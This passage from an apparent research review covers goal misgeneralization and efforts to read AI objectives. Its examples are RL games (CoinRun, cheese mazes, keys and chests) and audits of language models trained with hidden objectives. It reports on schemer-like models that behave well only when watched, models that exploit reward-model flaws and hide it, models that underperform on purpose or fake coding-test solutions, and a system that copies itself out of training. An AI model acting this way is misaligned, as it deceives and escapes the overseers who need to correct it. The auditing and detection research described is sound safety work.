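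This explanation implies that the instruction must actually bring out the trait, and some evidence supports this. *Inoculation Prompting* reports that only instructions with the right meaning work. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions that elicit the trait more strongly also tend to protect against it more strongly. It also reports that many instructions meant to bring out harmful behavior fail to do so, perhaps because the original model refuses. Of the ten rephrasings tried, "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor" worked best. The method can also have side effects. In one experiment, inoculating a model against answering in Spanish changed how much it learned to write in capital letters, for unclear reasons. The 2025 experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and left open whether the method works in reinforcement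 learning.

*Inoculation Prompting* suggests that an inoculated model may learn to show a trait only when a trigger is present, much as the agent in the gray and white corridors went for the coin only between gray walls. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this. In two sizes of the model Qwen2.5 and for two behaviors, some later prompts brought the suppressed behavior back, mainly those that put the model in an internal state similar to its state under the training instruction. This similarity predicted the behavior's return better than similar wording did. The evidence is correlational, and the researchers had not yet tested whether changing the internal state would bring the behavior back.

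"Be a good adviser" and "be a good adviser unless someone asks for a villain" both fit an inoculated model's ordinary behavior, so someone who tested the model only with ordinary questions could not tell which objective it had.

### How much the starting model decides

Researchers can compare the influence of the starting model with that of the fine-tuning data by swapping datasets between models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did this for *cognitive biases*, or systematic errors of judgment. One example is *anchoring*, where a model suggests a larger budget share after a question mentions an irrelevant 74 percent. The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, using three seeds per combination, and compared the resulting models across 32 biases.

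Models that shared a starting model had more similar biases than models that shared only fine-tuning data. Changing the random seed added a little variation. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned. OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in pretraining data, so comparing them doesn't separate the effects of these differences. The cheese experiment isolates the effect of the documents, because its two copies of the model were identical before training on them.

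How much the starting point matters can also depend on the task. In a small artificial setting, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) compares four models whose pretraining data contained different shares of unwanted behavior, from 32.5 to 100 percent. All four then received the same training in the desired behavior, followed by a few steps of training in the unwanted behavior on one task in one subject. When the task was easy, the pretraining share had little effect on how far the unwanted behavior spread to other subjects. When it was hard, the ratio of this spread to the change on the trained subject rose from about 0.20 to about 0.37 as the share increased.

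In these experiments, the starting model's influence on the choice of objective depended on the later training data, so no single percentage describes it. When the later data fit two objectives equally well, as the cheese conversations did, the starting model can almost entirely determine which one the trained model adopts. When the later data are plentiful and bear directly on the behavior, the advantage of a good start can become too small to measure, as it did for Qwen3. The closest thing to an estimate for the spread of misalignment across questions is Zhang and colleagues' figure of 20 to 50 percent. This is probably a lower limit on the starting model's contribution, since their simple predictor may have missed some of the relevant information in the model's activity.

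The starting model and the training data do not fully determine a trained system's objective. All 100 BERT models had the same pretrained weights and training examples, but only some of them failed every sentence pair in which the doctor and the lawyer swapped places.

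## Whether more varied training removes the ambiguity

Some BERT models relied on a shortcut because their training data contained little evidence against it. An obvious remedy is to add that evidence. In the corridor, a developer could move the coin around during training, so that an agent that always stepped right would lose reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) attributes goal misgeneralization to training with a limited amount of data, which suggests that more data would fix it. But experiments with small video games suggest that even large amounts of varied training can leave the ambiguity in place if situations that distinguish the objectives never appear or appear too rarely.

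### A hundred thousand levels with the coin in one place

In CoinRun, the player starts at the left side of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of points. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot do well by memorizing a few routes. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the enemies and obstacles but usually ran to the end of the level without the coin. This happened across random seeds, so a bias common to all the runs must have favored the unintended behavior.

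"Go to the end wall" and "keep moving right" both fit this behavior, so the researchers built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. The network had two outputs, an *actor* that chose moves and a *critic* that estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and a visible coin did not clearly change them. But the actor went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases. Someone looking for the network's goal might reasonably have picked the critic's estimates, but the actor's moves did not follow them.

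The researchers then trained more agents with randomly placed coins in some levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of levels made the failure much rarer, and doing it in more levels reduced it further.

Other experiments show that the kind of variety matters. In a maze game, researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. Agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. When the cheese is only a few squares from the corner, an agent can head for the corner and then look for the cheese, so training on such mazes does little to discourage that habit.

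In another maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. Position was no longer a clue, but color and shape still went together. When the agent then had a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89 percent of the time.

### Keys, chests and trees

In Keys and Chests, an agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Langosco and colleagues trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where almost every key was worth collecting. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes tried to reach the keys in the inventory display at the corner of the screen.

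Collecting keys may be easier to learn than opening chests, because the agent has to pick up a key before it can open a chest. The penalty for collecting more keys than it needs is also small. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.999, a 20-step detour lowers the value of the next chest by only about 2 percent.

In Tree Gridworld, by Shah and colleagues, an agent that never stopped learning developed an unintended goal during training. It earned reward for chopping trees. The best long-run policy was to chop slowly enough for the trees to grow back, but the agent learned to chop as fast as possible and wiped them out. According to the team's follow-up post, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, the trees eventually returned and the agent recovered, but it could not have recovered if the extinction had been permanent.

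Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the forest replaces one tree every ten steps. A clumsy agent that needs 20 steps to fell a tree can chop at full speed without thinning the forest, so "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" lead to the same actions. Once the agent can fell a tree every two steps, the two objectives conflict, so the agent's own improvement has created the situation that distinguishes them. The follow-up post concludes that the line between training and testing is not crucial, since a system that never stops learning always acts in the present with training only from its past. An agent can also do something irreversible before further training corrects it. The post's example is a system that copies itself to a server where it receives no more training.

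### Telling a goal from a fixed rule

To call this behavior goal misgeneralization, an observer has to show that the agent was pursuing a goal. Langosco and colleagues do this by comparing two explanations of a recorded route. In the *agent model*, the system heads for a particular square but sometimes makes a random move. In the *device model*, it follows a fixed rule that depends only on what is directly in front of it, such as a wall or an empty cell, also with occasional random moves. Since the observer doesn't know the square, the rule or the error rate, they average each model's probability for the route over all the possibilities. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new situation and its routes there are more probable under the agent model than under the device model. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate goal.

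If a route turns halfway across open floor, the device detects only an empty cell ahead, which wouldn't trigger a turn, so the device model has to treat the turn as a random move. The agent model starts at a disadvantage because it spreads its probability over about 400 squares, but with the right square it predicts nearly every step. For routes that led to the goal's old position, the natural log of the probability was −14.1 under the agent model and −30 under the device model, so the agent model made those routes about e^15.9, or eight million, times as probable.

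The evidence for the test is limited, however, because the researchers scripted these routes to imitate different kinds of policy and did not apply the test to the trained CoinRun agents. An agent that runs right and jumps over obstacles looks a lot like a device, so CoinRun, the best-known case of goal misgeneralization, might not pass the test.

### Why rare evidence can lose

Suppose reaching the coin is worth 1, and the coin is away from the right end in a fraction α of training levels. A policy that seeks the coin earns 1 in every level. A policy that seeks the right end earns 1 only when the coin is there, for an average of 1 − α. The coin-seeking policy's average advantage is therefore α, which is 0.02 if the coin is elsewhere in 2 percent of levels.

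Adding a few varied levels to training may not be enough to overcome the bias of the training process. Suppose this bias acts like a penalty of 0.03 (an invented figure) on any policy that has to locate the coin, and that a policy that ignores the coin fails in a share α of training levels. The coin policy scores 0.97 whatever α is. The other policy scores higher when α is 2 percent (0.98) and lower when α is 5 percent (0.95). A single counterexample rules out a function that has to get every training example right, but reinforcement learning improves average reward, and a policy can fail in rare cases and still have a high average.

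Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of this for training that gets within some margin ε of the best possible average return, where returns lie between 0 and 1. If the two goals conflict in a fraction α of training levels, and α is no larger than ε, at least one policy within the margin pursues the wrong goal in all of those levels. It loses at most 1 in each of them and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is at most α. If the goals conflict in a fraction β of deployment levels, and pursuing the wrong goal loses more than C in each, the policy's average loss in deployment is more than βC. For example, with α at 1 percent, β at 90 percent and C at 0.5, it loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.45 in deployment. The theorem shows that training may produce such a policy, not that it will, because the researchers chose not to model inductive bias.

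The agent also has few chances to learn from rare levels. The experiments that accompanied the theorem ran 256 copies of the game in parallel. If each copy gets one new level per update and α is 0.1 percent, about three quarters of the updates include no distinguishing level. With α at 0.001 percent, a run of 200 million steps would include about 16 distinguishing levels.

| Game | What went together in training | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
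|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin and the right end | 2% greatly reduced failures (the smallest share tried above zero) |
| Cheese in the corner | The cheese and the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | The cheese and a dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Few keys and many chests | About 10% |

The last three games, from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, have thresholds that differ by a factor of ten even though the mazes and networks are similar, so the 2 percent figure from CoinRun is not a general rule. Much longer training in the dish game lowered its threshold only slightly.

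### Training on the levels with the most regret

If distinguishing levels are rare, a developer can search for them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use *regret*, which is the best return anyone could achieve in a level minus the return the agent actually gets. Take the corridor agent that always steps right, with a discount rate of 0.9. When the coin is at the right end, the best return is 0.9 and the agent gets it, so its regret is 0. When the coin is at the left end, the best return is still 0.9 but the agent gets nothing, so its regret is 0.9. *Minimax-regret* training aims for the policy whose worst-case regret is as small as possible. In practice, it works like this:

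1. The program generates new levels at the usual frequencies, has the agent play them, and estimates its regret in each.
2. It keeps the levels with the highest regret in a store of 4,096.
3. The agent trains on levels from the store, and the program updates their regret. As the agent masters a level, its regret falls and other levels replace it.
4. A more flexible version also adds copies of stored levels with a dozen small random edits, such as a moved wall.

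Nobody has to know in advance which unintended goal the agent might learn. If the agent ignores the cheese, mazes with the cheese away from the corner have high regret, so the store fills with them.

Low scores are a poor guide to which levels to train on, because many of the lowest-scoring levels are impossible. If a wall seals off the coin, every agent would score 0, so the regret is 0 and the regret-based method passes over the level. In experiments that selected levels by low score instead, the store quickly filled with levels where the agent earned nothing, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary mazes.

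They also prove a guarantee for agents that can see the whole level. One policy can then in principle be optimal in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy whose worst-case regret is at most ε falls short of the optimal return by at most ε on average in any mixture of those levels, however rare the levels that distinguish the objectives were in training.

Real training only approximates this. In the corner game, every version of the method worked when 1 percent of the levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed about 10 percent. The strongest version generalized well in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001 percent. But it relied on an algorithm that solved each maze to find the best possible return, which developers would usually lack. In Keys and Chests, this meant comparing 21,600 orders of collecting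 things.

A more realistic version estimates the best possible score in a level as the highest score the agent has ever achieved there. This works badly in Keys and Chests, where the version that edits levels did worse than ordinary training. If an agent has never done well in a level with few chests, the estimate is too low and its regret looks small. Even some agents that mostly succeeded failed at certain cheese positions when the researchers tested 122 of them in one maze.

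### Learning several rewards and making them disagree

Another approach is to resolve the ambiguity after the initial training. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on the usual levels of *CoinRun*, where the coin is at the right end. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any reward. From the images the agent recorded there, an algorithm called ACE produced two reward functions that both fit the original training, one for reaching the right end and one for getting the coin. A person who saw an example of success under each could choose between them. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps using the chosen function as its reward.

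ACE is proprietary, and the paper does not explain how it finds the two functions. The paper describes a related published method for classifiers, which trains one network with several outputs. Every output must fit the labeled examples. On unlabeled examples, training penalizes mutual information between the outputs, a measure of how much one output's answers reveal about another's. In CoinRun, two outputs that both tracked the right end would reveal each other's answers completely. The penalty would push one of them toward another feature that fits the labeled levels, and the coin is an obvious candidate.

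| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, with random jumps | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both rewards | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose the coin reward | 71.7% |

The first row shows how often an agent gets the coin by accident. Armstrong and colleagues therefore compare gains over that baseline, which are 16.2 points for the last agent and 3.6 for ordinary training. They also describe a case in which the ordinary agent kept jumping against the right wall while the ACE agent went back for the coin. They claim in their title to have solved goal misgeneralization, but this result comes from one game, and most of their evidence comes from an algorithm that their company keeps secret.

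A human made only one choice, which was possible only because the agent had already visited levels in which the two rewards differed. Exploring such levels without rewards takes less effort than scoring every action in them, so the method makes variety easier to provide. It still needs levels that distinguish the possible objectives. If the 50 levels had always shown a coin and never another round object, the algorithm would have had no basis for separating "get the coin" from "get the round thing".

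### Where variety stops helping

Developers can randomize only what they think of varying. Suppose ten yes-or-no features always accompany the reward in training, such as a yellow object, a round object and a wall nearby. An agent could require any combination of them, so 1,023 different rules fit the training. Randomizing all ten features would separate these rules, but if an eleventh feature that nobody listed also always accompanied the reward, "get the coin" and "get the coin when the eleventh feature is present" would both still fit. Regret-based training makes this easier because a program searches for levels that distinguish the rules, but it searches only the levels that its generator and edits can produce. When training had no distinguishing levels, the method that only replayed levels could not find any. The editing method succeeded if its edits could move the cheese, which means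 the developers had already thought to vary the cheese's position.

Developers also have to be able to build a situation in which the competing objectives lead to different behavior. An objective that matches the intended one until 2030 will pass every test that uses today's date, though a simulated later date could expose it. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes a harder case. It compares a model that does what its designers intend with a "deceptive model" that, like a schemer, behaves well in training to avoid a penalty. Adding training situations in which the deceptive model expects a penalty won't distinguish the two. Developers would need a situation in which it believes it can get away with misbehaving, and a capable system may recognize that the situation is a test.

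Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that developers may need a different approach if they cannot create the situation before release. They cite work on agents that detect unfamiliar situations and, at a cost, ask an expert what to do.

Finally, someone has to score the behavior correctly. The minimax-regret guarantee assumes that the reward is reliable in distinguishing levels, but the researchers admit that reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. When the evaluator cannot recognize the right answer, as with the engineer and the subtle bugs, more varied training can reward the wrong objective more often.

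### From small games to language models

Goal misgeneralization does not require reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, a prompt with ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had two unknowns, and the model had to ask for their values before answering. Gopher handled new expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When an expression had no unknowns, it still asked a needless question, such as "What's 6?", before giving the answer. "Ask for whatever you need" and "always ask something first" both fit all ten examples, just as reaching the coin and reaching the right end both fit all 100,000 levels. But the model learned this habit from its prompt, without any change to its parameters, so the example does not show what training does to a model's lasting objectives.

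Such examples also reveal little about how common the problem is. According to *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, the Gopher example worked immediately, but the team had to adjust some game environments repeatedly before they got clean results. The agent that followed a bot through the colored spheres needed no such adjustments. The team also tested whether a model that summarized news articles would invent facts when it summarized essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but overall its behavior seemed odd, with no clear goal behind it.

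InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, shows why real cases are harder to classify. It would give detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. This may reflect an unintended goal or the raters' instructions to put helpfulness first during training. The researchers who trained the model guessed that some raters would have scored these answers highly and others would not. The model misgeneralized if the raters would have preferred a polite refusal; otherwise, it did what the training rewarded.

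Rare evidence should also have little influence on language models, since developers train them to improve an average score too. The thresholds from the games should not transfer, because they depend on how strongly a particular network favors the wrong goal. In the email-agent experiments, documents explaining the desired behavior cut the number of examples that one model needed by a factor of about 40, so the starting bias can greatly change how much evidence a model needs. The kind of variety matters for language models too, since misbehavior triggered by a date often survived safety training.

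These experiments all used small mazes, so they did not give regret-based training a comparable test. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the method to improve as AI systems do, because a more capable system should also be better at finding situations in which another system fails. But regret also depends on the best possible score, which an algorithm can calculate in a maze. For a request to a language model, even people may disagree about the best answer.

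## Whether an objective can be read from inside a model in advance

Sometimes developers cannot build a situation in which two objectives would lead to different behavior, or cannot score what a system does in it. They could still examine the system's parameters and internal activity to try to work out which objective it has. If the structural view is right about a system, this should be possible in principle, because the goal that will drive its choices already exists inside it. If the system has no definite objective, an examiner who names one should predict its choices no better than someone who never looked inside.

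### What would count as reading an objective

Suppose researchers pick a trained model, two objectives that fit its training behavior, and a set of situations where those objectives would lead to different behavior. Before the researchers run the model in these situations, an examiner studies its internals and writes down which objective it will follow in each one. The examiner passes the test if these predictions are more accurate than those of someone who didn't look inside the model.

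The model's own training record favors neither objective, but the rival may know from similar training runs that one is more likely. Of the hundred corridor agents imagined earlier, 90 went right when the coin was on the left, so a rival who predicts "right" for every agent is correct about 90 of them. An examiner who is correct about 85 does worse than that rival. An examiner who identifies eight of the ten coin-seekers and mistakes five of the other agents for coin-seekers is correct about 93, and does better.

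The examiner has to forecast the model's response from a general account of its internals, such as "this number is the score for coins, and the network takes the plan with the highest score". Calculating the response from the parameters doesn't count, since that is the same as running the model. The forecast also has to come before the result, because a large network has so many internal features that someone who already knows what it did can usually find one that fits.

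### A maze network with two pulls

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The agent has 3.5 million parameters, and during its training the cheese was always in the 5×5 block at the top right of the maze. The researchers put the cheese elsewhere and kept the 5,239 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner split.

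The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. In the rest, it headed for the corner or went to neither. "Get the cheese" therefore describes the agent better than "go to the corner" does, but it doesn't always predict where the agent goes.

The researchers then fitted a formula to the agent's choices using three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the straight-line and walking distances from the split to the cheese. On mazes left out of the fitting, it predicted the agent's choices correctly 82.4 percent of the time. The straight-line distance from the split to the cheese seemed to matter even after they accounted for the walking distance. An agent planning the quickest route would ignore the straight-line distance, because the walls determine how long the walk takes. Seeing the cheese nearby seems to trigger the pursuit.

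This formula predicts behavior in new mazes, but the researchers fitted it to the agent's behavior in other mazes of the same kind. It uses nothing from inside the network.

The researchers studied the network's internals separately. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16×16 grid of numbers laid out roughly like the maze. The researchers looked at pictures of these grids and found 11 channels whose high values were where the cheese was. They then replaced the values in these channels with values recorded in another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the split in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place.

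When the researchers set a single value in one channel, out of 32,768 values in the layer, to a large positive number, the agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for targets far from the route to the corner. Moving the cheese redirected the agent more reliably than any edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

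Knowledge of the channels did help predict new behavior. If the rest of the network gets the cheese's location from the 11 channels, then editing them to give a false location should mislead the agent, and it often did. But the test is to predict whether the agent will choose the cheese or the corner in an ordinary maze. Someone who had found the channels, redirected the agent with them and concluded that its objective was the cheese would have predicted "cheese" every time. That prediction is right in 71.4 percent of mazes, the same score as always guessing the more common outcome. Knowing how the network tracks the cheese doesn't reveal how strongly the cheese attracts the agent compared with the corner.

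Strengthening one pull is also not the same as weakening the other. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector", the difference in the layer's activity with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, much as hiding the cheese would, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew the agent there, but subtracting it had no effect. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. This is close to the interpretationist's description of the gray-and-white agent, with distance in place of wall color.

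### Finding an objective that somebody planted

Language models are much larger, and their possible objectives are harder to list than "cheese" and "corner". Researchers therefore plant an objective in a model and ask other people to find it. In the best-known exercise of this kind, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in *reward models*, the automatic scorers that stand in for human raters during training, and to conceal that it was doing so (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). Four human teams then investigated the model without being told its objective (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). Three of the four found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

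People can play such a game only once, because afterward they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a rerun with AI agents as the investigators, which can play many times and so allow a comparison of different kinds of access. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools that examine its internals. A single agent found the objective 13 percent of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 percent. Both the data search and the internal tools were key to finding the objective. The researchers had used this game to develop the agents, so the agents may succeed less often on other models.

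This is good evidence that people and agents can uncover a planted objective, but it differs from the prediction test. A team won by naming the objective the trainers had planted, without having to predict what the model would do in a situation where the candidate objectives lead to different choices. Searching the training data also reveals how the model was trained, which is different from reading its objective from its internals. And the model may not have the planted objective, since it can learn something other than what its trainers meant to teach.

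One of the agents' successes identified a habit without showing what objective, if any, lay behind it. A tool that reads the model's internals suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by questioning the model. A model that recommends bottled water because the scorer likes such answers would behave the same way as one that has merely picked up the habit. If both learned that the scorer now disliked bottled water, only the first would stop recommending it.

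### Internal tools against careful questioning

Testing a single model gives little evidence of whether internal tools help in general. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They trained in each behavior using either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

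With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent without looking inside the model. It had a second AI write many varied openings, which the target model then continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Tools that looked inside the model helped on the easiest quarter of the models, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with conversation alone, partly because it used up effort on false leads.

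Internal evidence sometimes gave the investigator relevant clues. Some models criticized AI regulation, but only when a specific law came up, and in one version the investigator noticed this in 1 of 16 attempts. A *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activity into features that people can label, found features for AI governance and criticism of government. The investigator then asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts, but the outside tool with the varied openings succeeded in 15. In another case, the autoencoder found features for programming contest formats in a model that faked its solutions to coding tests, but the investigator still failed to guess what the model was doing.

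These results favor investigating without looking inside the model, but they depend on the investigator's skill as well as the tools. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a more skilled one might have made better use of the same features. However, the behaviors were planted by narrow training, which Sheshadri and colleagues note changes a small, readable part of a network. These models may therefore be easier to examine than models whose unwanted aims arose on their own over a long training run.

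### Character as an explanation of broad misbehavior

Emergent misalignment is a more natural case because nobody plants the general tendency. One explanation is that narrow training on bad answers strengthens a character that the model can already play. In 2025, Wang and colleagues, in *Persona features control emergent misalignment*, and Chen and colleagues, in *Persona vectors*, looked for such characters inside models. They and other teams found *directions* linked to stable tendencies such as malice or flattery. A direction is a pattern across many internal numbers that can be weakly or strongly present.

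Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, tested this idea by writing training answers to the same questions about health, careers and car maintenance in the voice of an evil, a flattering or a fact-inventing character. Two models fine-tuned on the evil answers showed far more malice on other subjects than models fine-tuned on merely incorrect advice, which showed almost none. The incorrect advice lowered scores on a general-knowledge test but the evil answers did not, so loss of ability can't explain the evil models' misbehavior.

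In a second experiment, the researchers attached the bad character to a trigger, such as a rare word at the start of the question. Half of the 1,000 examples had the trigger and a malicious answer, and the other half had neither. The trained models showed the character strongly when the trigger was present and hardly at all without it. An examiner who recorded a model's activity only on questions without the trigger might find no sign of the character.

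Both experiments mostly explain a kind of behavior that researchers already knew about. Su and colleagues did test predictions from their idea, and they report overlapping internal patterns behind the broad misbehavior, the triggered misbehavior and some successful attempts to talk models out of their safety training. But they had written the character into the data themselves, and their predictions were about models in general. They did not use a particular model's internals to predict how it would behave.

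Such a forecast would be easy to set up. Researchers could fine-tune a model on bad medical advice, measure how strongly an "evil" direction is active while it answers medical questions, and use that measurement to forecast how often it will give harmful advice about home repairs. The linear formula of Mukherjee and colleagues is already a good method for forecasting from behavior alone, and it needs only the model's rate of unsafe medical advice.

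Liu and colleagues came closer to the test when they predicted how training a model on one value would affect others. Predictions based on the model's internal activity were much better than those based on the values' written descriptions, although the descriptions were a weak baseline.

### Models trained to describe their own changes

Researchers can try to get a model to describe its own behavior instead of interpreting its internals themselves. Models often describe themselves unreliably when simply asked, so Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, train them to do it. They fine-tune hundreds of copies of one model, each with a known behavior, such as always choosing the cheapest home or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. Then they train a single *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters that fits onto any of the copies, so that each copy with the adapter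 describes its own behavior. They then attach the adapter to copies with behaviors that were not used to train it.

On the 56 models of *AuditBench*, an investigator with this adapter succeeded 59 percent of the time. Shenoy and colleagues give 53 percent for the next best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 percent for theirs, so the true lead may be small. The adapter also produced a useful signal on two models that another team had trained to hide their abilities. Ten earlier methods had failed to identify such models reliably. With the adapter, the two models claimed to be underperforming on purpose in 33.0 percent of their answers, but similar models that were not underperforming on purpose made the same claim in 15.8 percent of theirs, so a developer could not conclude much from one such answer.

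The result most relevant to objectives comes from a copy of the model from the 2025 audit, which exploits 52 different flaws in reward models. Its answers to 100 general questions included admissions of 2 of these behaviors without the adapter and 16 with it. It had picked up one of the 16 by generalizing, without being trained on it directly. But none of its answers included a statement that it was trying to get high scores from reward models.

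A list of 16 habits doesn't determine an objective, because it fits both a fitness-seeker that does whatever the scorer rewards and a kludge of separate tastes that training rewarded one by one. To tell them apart, someone would have to forecast what the model does when it learns of a scorer flaw that is not on the list. Perhaps the model has the general aim and the adapter failed to bring it out, since each copy in the adapter's training had only one behavior to report. Or the model may have no general aim. The one generalized behavior slightly favors the first possibility, but a taste can also spread to similar cases without a general aim.

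The researchers who trained these models knew about all of these behaviors. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, asked for reports on changes that nobody had necessarily intended. They collected 213 models that other people had fine-tuned and published, mostly for unrelated purposes. Using 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks, they measured how much more or less readily each model complied than the model it came from. They trained adapters on some of the models and nine of the categories, and tested them on the remaining models and categories.

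The hardest test used new models and new categories together. An answer was correct if it correctly identified whether the model had become safer, riskier or neither. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the two families of models.

| How the answer was produced | Qwen3-14B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Asking the model, without an adapter | 22.3 | 31.8 |
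| Always giving the commonest answer in the training data | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 45.0 | 47.1 |
| Adapter of the earlier type | 47.0 | 43.6 |
| New adapter, which processes the fine-tuning's changes separately | 56.3 | 51.9 |

This study comes closest to the prediction test of the studies in this area, because the reports concerned models and subjects absent from the adapter's training and the researchers compared them with simple guesses. The new adapter beat the best simple guess by 7.9 points on Qwen and by 0.9 on Gemma. On a second measure, which weights the three answers equally, it did worse on Gemma than both the earlier adapter and the classifier, which suggests that it did little more there than repeat the most common answer. When the models were familiar and only the categories were new, the classifier did slightly better overall than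 the new adapter. Yoshida and colleagues accept that these scores alone don't show a clear practical advantage, and they see more promise in the adapters' longer written reports.

Even a perfect score here would not identify the model's objective. A model that has become more willing to help with fraud may have learned to please users, lost its tendency to refuse, or begun to pursue harm as a goal. All three explanations predict a shift toward "riskier", but they predict different behavior when the user objects to the harm.

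### Reasoning that a model writes down

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A sentence such as "the user will never check this, so I can fake the result" can be direct evidence of a motive if the answer depends on the written reasoning. An experimenter can test this by editing the text and seeing whether the answer changes, just as Mini and colleagues edited the record of the cheese. But training can also shape the written reasoning. The models in *AuditBench* kept showing their hidden behaviors after learning not to confess them, so a model's statements can differ from its conduct. An honest reporter and an evaluation simulator could both write "this code looks correct to me". Reasoning written during training is therefore part of the training behavior, and it can fit several objectives as easily as the model's actions do.

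### What a successful forecast would show

Suppose an examiner looks inside a corridor agent, concludes that it seeks the coin, and correctly predicts its choices in twenty new corridors where most agents trained the same way go right. The examiner has then found something that was already in place when training ended and that determined all twenty choices. The agent's training behavior fit more than one objective, but evidence inside the agent showed which one it had.

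The success would not prove that "coin" is the correct label, since "get the round thing" might have led to the same twenty forecasts. The result would also apply only to the agent before any notebook or further training changed it.

Successfully forecasting an agent's behavior from its internals would not settle the dispute over what an objective is. An interpretationist could say that the agent counts as wanting the coin because this best explains its behavior, and that looking inside was just a quick way to find the explanation. An examiner could also forecast every move of the habit network after finding "step right" stored for every cell, although on the structural view that network has no objective. To show that an agent is pursuing an outcome, the forecasts would have to cover cases where its usual moves no longer lead to that outcome, for example by predicting that the agent will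 detour around a new wall to reach the coin.

Failure to find an objective is harder to interpret. The tools may be poor, the agent's goal may be spread across parts of the network that nobody has found, or the agent may have no definite goal. More than one of these explanations can apply at once, as the maze network shows. Researchers missed some of the parts that track cheese, so better tools would probably improve forecasts of the agent's behavior. But even a perfect forecast might consist of a long list of distances and conditions, with no single goal.
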